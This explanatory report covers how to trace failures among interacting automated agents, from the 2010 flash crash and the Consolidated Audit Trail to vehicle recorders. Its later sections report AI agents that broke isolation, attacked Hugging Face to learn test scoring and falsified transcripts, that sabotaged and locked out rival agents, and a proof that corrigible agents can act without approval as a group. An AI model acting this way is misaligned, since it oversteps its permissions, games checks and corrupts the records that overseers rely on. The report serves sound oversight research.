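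The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of actual causation that handles such cases. In the version Halpern published in 2015, a set of events caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. Changing those events would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while holding some other facts as they actually were.
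3. No smaller part of the set passes the same test.

Moving one tractor doesn't clear the taxiway, but moving both does. The cause is therefore the pair, and each tractor is part of it.

Holding facts fixed matters when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose a hovering drone makes a tractor halt on a crossing. If the drone had not been there, the tower would have ordered the tractor to halt at the same spot a second later. Under the but-for test, the drone is not a cause, since the tractor would have stopped anyway. But the tower never sent the order. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the drone, the tractor drives on, so the drone caused the stop.

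Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of responsibility, which falls as more events would have had to change together to prevent the failure. Each of the two tractors on the taxiway scores one half. Changing either vehicle's design would have prevented the bus crash, so both designs score 1. The scores can add up to more than 1, so a court can't use them directly as shares of the damages.

The definition also depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to choose which events go into the model and which alternatives are realistic. However cause is defined, the investigator needs records of what happened, and to say that the tractor would have waited, they also need its software or at least a trustworthy description of it.

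### Incidents that nobody was looking for

Investigators can trace a failure only if someone notices it. In aviation, monitoring programmes revealed most of the known incidents involving the TCAS reversal flaw. Zeitlin and colleagues add that such events turned up whenever anyone ran a programme to detect them, and that they were not confined to particular airlines, altitudes or regions.

Finding these failures took several kinds of record. The European programme combined aircraft recorder data, radar data, and reports from pilots and controllers. This was possible only because airlines and the French air navigation service cooperated. In the United States, a sensor near Boston had been recording aircraft movements within about 60 nautical miles since 1994, along with the advisories those aircraft transmitted.

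Even these programmes probably missed most incidents. Zeitlin and colleagues' figures give a lowest plausible estimate of about seven events a year in Europe and a central estimate of nearly 60. Observers found eight in roughly five years, which is less than a quarter of the events on the low estimate and about 3% on the central one. Both estimates are rough, but on either one, a lack of reports is weak evidence that the system is safe. Operators of drones and tractors who see no interaction failures may have no programme that could detect one.

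### Reconstructing 6 May 2010

The best measurement of how hard it is to reconstruct a failure across many firms comes from the American stock market. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that on 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of it in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Trading programs from many firms were buying and selling on dozens of linked markets at the time. More than 300 stocks and funds fell by over 60%, and some shares that had been worth $30 moments earlier sold for a penny.

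Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stocks, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that they published a preliminary report on 18 May and the final one on 30 September, 147 days after a fall that lasted about five minutes.

The SEC later described the difficulties in the Federal Register (2012). The CFTC's staff had finished a detailed analysis of the main stock-index future by early July. That contract traded on a single exchange with a complete record of the orders. Stocks traded in many places, and the SEC's staff needed nearly five months to rebuild the lists of orders waiting to buy and sell. They merged more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges, which still covered only an estimated 90% of the day's trades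 and orders.

When one firm passed an order to another, the order could appear in both firms' records, and the staff couldn't reliably identify the duplicates. They also couldn't put events from different sources in the right sequence. Investigators needed the sequence to learn whether buyers had disappeared before or after prices fell, and whether the trouble had begun in futures or in stocks. The finished reconstruction showed that buyers disappeared from the futures market first.

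The records usually showed which broker handled an order but not which customer placed it, and one customer could have different names at different brokers. A separate system identified customers, but it covered only completed trades and generally gave the date without the time.

Some gaps were permanent because, if one firm reported sending an order and the second firm didn't report receiving it, neither had to correct its report. In early 2012, about 0.5% of each day's events remained unmatched in the main audit system for stockbrokers, and over a longer period the share was more than twice that. In the airport crash, the bus's log could likewise contain a broadcast that was missing from the tractor's, and that broadcast might be the one needed to trace the failure.

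A nearly complete record did not settle the cause of the 2010 flash crash either. The final report described how an automated program selling 75,000 futures contracts interacted with other firms' algorithms. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who had placed large futures orders he planned to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the CFTC concluded that he was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance. Aldrich and colleagues were still examining the causes in January 2016, with what they called the first analysis of every order at millisecond detail.

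### What the Consolidated Audit Trail cost

In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build one record of all orders in American stocks and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges reported that it was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how the CAT joins firms' records. Each firm reports what it did with an order and includes an identifying number. A central computer links the numbers into a chain and gives the chain its own number. Regulators can then follow an order from the first broker to its completion or cancellation, however many firms handled it. They can also use a code to follow one customer's trades across several brokers.

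The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) addresses the duplicate orders and missing customer information that investigators faced in 2010. The SEC said in 2012 that such a record could have dramatically shortened the investigation. That seems likely, but it is only a prediction. CAT doesn't include futures, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine it with futures records to find out which market fell first.

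CAT data has proved useful in smaller cases. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* mentions that the SEC cited it when prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading on advance knowledge of other people's orders).

CAT cost far more than expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The industry had also spent over $500 million building it by 2025, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. One reason for the higher cost is that trading grew. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. At that volume, the original 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million records.

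Some of the savings limit what investigators can do. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to delete data older than three years, as RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports. If that rule had applied to records of the 2010 crash, the exchanges could have deleted them two years before prosecutors charged Sarao.

Privacy objections have also changed the system. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, defending people's right to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Trade groups warned of "Orwellian" threats to investors' privacy, according to PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*. Since January 2026, CAT no longer has to hold customers' names and addresses, so a regulator who wants to know who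 is behind a code has to ask the broker. This is a reasonable compromise, because investigators can find a suspicious pattern without names and then request only the names they need.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take over CAT and pay its own costs from money that Congress provides. The proposal would also extend some clock-synchronisation requirements to the exchanges for the first time. CAT currently has 29 owners and has been hard to manage, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, had asked for the takeover in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, complaining of cost overruns and risks to data. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had urged the SEC in June not to dismantle the system any further.

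Copying CAT in transport would be harder than it looks from these figures, because satellite operators, unlike American brokers and exchanges, don't all answer to one regulator that can order them to report.

### Attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation

Reid and colleagues identify four tasks that become harder when agents from several companies interact, one of which is finding out what happened. All four arise at the airport.

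*Attribution* means working out which agents, and which people or companies behind them, were responsible for an outcome. For a single agent, this is mostly record-keeping. With several agents, investigators may have to reconstruct the chain of actions, and there may be no single fault to find, as in the bus crash.

*Authorisation* means making sure that each agent acts on somebody's authority and stays within it. The tower software had permission to direct tractors, but it isn't obvious that that permission covered starting another program to direct them.

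*Oversight* means that people can see what agents are doing, understand it and intervene. One person can oversee two tractors, but not two hundred agents exchanging messages ten times a second, even if every message is readable.

*Evaluation* means checking that the agents are fit for their purpose, before they start work and for as long as they run. A test of the bus and the tractor together would be out of date after either maker's next update.

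An audit trail helps most with attribution. It also helps with authorisation if it records who gave each agent its instructions, and with evaluation because engineers can turn recorded incidents into new tests. It helps much less with oversight, because a person would have seen even a complete record of the junction only after the crash.

### Recorders for automated vehicles

Road regulators have begun to require some of these records. United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that can steer and brake themselves within a motorway lane. It requires a recorder that logs the software version in use and when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. China's national standard for recorders in automated vehicles took effect in January 2026.

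The UN recorder is useful for establishing whether a person or the software was driving, but much less useful for tracing interactions between vehicles. Its timestamps only have to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse to reveal the 0.9-second delay in the bus's broadcasts. It also isn't required to record messages from other vehicles.

American cars commonly have a different device, an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar readings from the last seconds before a crash. In December 2024 the American road safety regulator lengthened the required period from five seconds to 20, with ten readings a second. That is detailed enough for the junction, but the rule doesn't require recorders to store the time of day. Investigators can use the moment of impact to line up the records of two cars that hit each other, but not the record of a third car that caused the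 crash by braking and then drove away undamaged.

Recorders for interaction failures would need to log accurate times and the messages each vehicle sent and received. They would also have to save data after a near miss or a long standoff, even though no vehicles touched. Baggage tractors would need a separate rule, because road regulations were not written for vehicles that stay inside an airport.

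### Identifiers and open registers

An investigator also has to find out whom to ask. American rules require most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and speed, and the location of their operator or takeoff point. The FAA can match the identifier to a registered owner, which leads investigators to the right company. The broadcast doesn't include the software version, so they can't use it to identify the program the drone was running.

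In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems, which could be linked to information such as a system's incident history. Each running copy would need its own identifier, since one maker's program may run in thousands of places at once. Reid and colleagues count identity registries and shared logs among the infrastructure that other safety measures depend on. An identifier is most useful when somebody checks it before an agent joins the system. An unknown drone can omit its identifier or copy another drone's, and voluntary registration would miss the operators that investigators have the most trouble finding.

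Open registers go further by recording commitments where others can read them as they are made. The register that NASA and SpaceX tested lets two satellite operators see which of them has agreed to move its satellite. If an accident follows, investigators don't have to rely on what either operator remembers agreeing to by email. But the register covers only what operators choose to enter, and it doesn't show why an agent failed to keep a commitment.

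A register can also protect a log without revealing it. Every minute, the tractor's maker could run its log through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string in the register. Changing a single entry in the log would produce a different string. An investigator who later received the log could recalculate the string and check that it matched the published one. Web browsers already rely on public registers protected by hash functions to expose fraudulent website certificates. The method proves that nobody changed the log after the maker published the string, but not that the log was accurate or complete.

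### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Recording decisions alone might be affordable. If an airport had 1,000 agents that each wrote ten records a second, they would produce about 315 billion records a year. At CAT's cost per record, these would cost about $500,000, plus the cost of building a new system. Sensor data would need far more storage. Adding a one-megabyte image to each record would produce 864 terabytes a day. Operators could delete images after a few minutes unless two agents came unusually close or stood still for too long, but someone would have to define those limits in advance.

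Those images would show airport staff at work and, outside the airport, anyone who walked past a robotaxi. Replacing names with codes protects people less here than it does in trading records, because a car's daily route can reveal where its passenger lives. Deleting the data soon after it is collected protects people better, but it would also erase the evidence of any flaw that takes years to recognise, as the flaw in TCAS did.

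Makers' secrets are easier to protect. An independent laboratory could keep a sealed copy of every software version and run it at an investigator's request. The investigator would learn that the tractor waits when it assumes a one-second delay, without seeing its code. Makers would have to deposit each update when they released it, so that the laboratory already had the right version when a crash happened. Military operators would probably refuse, and they share airspace and orbits with everyone else.

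## What changes when agents create and instruct other agents?

An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write new programs and start other agents while it works. Nobody releases these, so a laboratory cannot keep a copy of every software version. The agent gives the new agents their goals in ordinary sentences, so what they do depends partly on wording that no engineer has tested.

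Even the first agent may have several makers. Reid and colleagues divide such an agent into three parts: a model that plans, a program called the harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it, and further software, called the scaffold, that adds tools such as memory. One company may supply the model and another the harness, while the operator writes the instructions. A change to any of these can change the agent's behaviour.

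The number of agents can also grow much faster than an airport's supply of tractors. If one program starts three agents in the first minute, and each new agent starts three more in the following minute, there are 121 programs after four minutes, perhaps all sending orders to the same few tractors. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

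### A program that no person wrote

At the imagined airport, the tower software started a second program when a gate closed at 9:50. If both programs were built on language models, the chain of events could go like this.

1. The airport company instructs the tower software to keep bags moving, and to keep tractors off the taxiway crossing when an aircraft is near.
2. The tower software starts a routing agent and tells it to find the fastest way round the closed gate. It doesn't mention the crossing, because no tractor route uses it at the time.
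3. The routing agent starts three helpers. One of them writes a short program that sends the tractors their new routes.
4. The routing agent and its helpers shut down after four minutes, but the short program keeps running. At 10:30 it sends a tractor over the crossing in front of an airliner.

The airport company gave a safe instruction, but the second step dropped half of it. Neither the supplier of the tower software nor the supplier of the language model ever saw the short program. An investigator who compared the official software versions at 9:00 and 10:30 would find no difference, and the same model might write a different program if asked again.

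A law could make the airport company liable for everything its software starts, but an investigator would still need a copy of the program and of every instruction along the chain, not just an identifier for the tower software. The airport could require the tower software to save these copies, to pass on its safety limits word for word, and to stop every program it has started, directly or through others, when the job ends.

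### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks and meant each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

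Many of the agents were working on tasks from other agents. One agent, which no person had put in charge, sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after writing that it should not harm outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had given any. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

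OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training its models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them on shared tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the outside investigators did not examine the training.

The incident wasn't purely an interaction failure, because the agents broke their instructions. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the 1,200 were not a fair sample. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In later tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do this. The hundredfold difference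 also shows that recording only the model's version wouldn't be enough to reproduce an agent's behaviour.

Even with one company holding all the records, the investigation was hard. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. The agents under investigation had also falsified results in at least 96 transcripts. The known falsifications were small tests and easy to spot, but they show that an agent may be able to falsify its own audit trail, so the agent must not have access to the recorder.

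### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic set up a conflict to see what its agents would do. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

Each instruction was reasonable alone, but at most one agent could succeed. With every model, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes in disguise. In most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. But more capable models were not consistently more peaceful. Agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating.

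A truce could also go against what an agent's user had asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see whose version performed best. In one, the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the jobs their users had assigned. Similarly, a courier company's drone might give up a landing pad at an airport after losing a contest with a rival's drone, without the company knowing.

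In both the incident and the experiment, all the agents came from one developer and worked on software, so applying the results to vehicles from many makers is an inference. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents "won't all be Claudes". Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a mixed group might be less likely to join an attack together, but it might also find a truce harder to reach. A tractor that accepts only a fixed set of commands can't obey a "GO" from a passing drone, so the same problems are more likely to start in the software that directs vehicles than in the vehicles themselves.

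### Accepting correction alone and in a group

Such trouble may occur even if an operator uses only corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or switch them off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that are corrigible alone may not be corrigible as a group.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting has a value u, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of zero. The person knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

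e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent knows only that u is likely to be near some average μ, with a standard deviation of σ. It is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. When its uncertainty follows a bell curve, this is true exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. An agent that is surer than this of a good result does better to act, because it expects to lose more from wrong refusals than it gains from right ones.

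With several agents, each one's best choice depends on the others' choices. A combination of choices is an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if all the agents waiting is an equilibrium and no agent in any equilibrium would do better by not waiting. They call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off.

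The proof looks at what one agent adds when another is already acting. If the two actions together are worth f(u₁, u₂), the first agent adds

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

It then faces the same decision as a lone agent, with z in place of u₁. If the values simply add up, z equals u₁, so agents that wait alone also wait together, however many there are. This might fit two tractors at opposite ends of an airport. If their routes cross, the value of both trips together isn't the sum of their separate values, and z can fall outside the range in which the agent waits. For example, when σ and β are both 1, an agent waits if μ is at most 0.5, so an agent with a μ of 0.4 waits when alone. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, the average of z is 0.55, and the agent acts without approval.

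In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both run, they split the budget, so the combined value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent waits when it is alone, because it values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48. The table shows what each expects when neither switches off, with agent 1's figure first.

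| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whichever column applies, and Agent 2 then does better by launching too. Each expects far less than if both had waited, but an agent that waits alone lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

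The agents fail even though they aren't rivals. Both receive the same actual payoff as the manager and disagree only about what it will be. But both start very close to the limit of 0.5. By the paper's formula, each would wait, even if the other launched, if it expected less than 0.2 from its own campaign and the matching loss from the other's. The failure also depends on the manager making mistakes, since a perfect manager would always choose the best option and waiting could never be worse.

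The analysis of values that can't simply be added together covers two agents with one overseer. The agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, and don't learn from each other's behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues expect several overseers with different interests to make matters worse, and say communication could help or harm. An earlier version of their paper illustrates rivalry with two countries' cyber-defence agents. If both agents wait for approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act without it, each gets 3, but a country whose agent waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

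### The case for negotiation

Agents that can communicate in ordinary language might settle conflicts that no protocol covers. If the tractor at the landing pad could have told the drone why it was waiting, the drone could have climbed out of the way. Gao, Wu and colleagues argue in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) that language can carry intentions and reasons between vehicles with different software. Investigators could also read the messages after a crash.

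*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested negotiation between cars in simulated traffic. Cars whose paths might conflict form a group and take turns proposing what to do. A program on one car scores the plan for agreement, safety and efficiency, then returns criticism for another round. Faster software controls each car while they negotiate. The system's success rate was 11% higher than that of existing methods in difficult situations where the cars' routes conflicted.

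Language alone isn't enough for agents to coordinate, however. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that cars run by language models coordinated poorly in simulation until they had practised together. After a failed run, the cars' agents discussed what had gone wrong and saved the lessons for next time. The large models took 10 seconds to make a decision, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres. Cui and colleagues cut this to less than half a second by training one small model on what the large ones had learned. But they assumed that the cars would try to help one another. Cars from rival makers that meet once at a junction would have no shared practice and might not try to help one another.

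*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) uses language models to keep small drones apart. *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (2025) models the air traffic centres at Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta as self-interested agents that bargain over the routes of 30 flights.

Negotiating agents also have to judge what others tell them. In an Anthropic test, agents chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which was sometimes false. As the false reports became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In another test, each agent in a group of four held part of the evidence for a decision. The agents could talk to each other but did not always share the fact that mattered. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases and the other models' groups in 17 to 36%, although a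 single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

Negotiation therefore suits conflicts that leave time to check a claim or ask a person, such as a standoff at a landing pad or a satellite conjunction several days away. TCAS has only seconds to prevent a collision, so a fixed tie-break is much safer than negotiation. Slower negotiations need a fixed rule too, in case the agents can't agree. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) sets up a comparison for power grids between agents that bargain directly, agents that use a mediator and agents that follow a fixed procedure. The same comparison with vehicles from several makers would show whether negotiation settles conflicts that a fixed rule can't.
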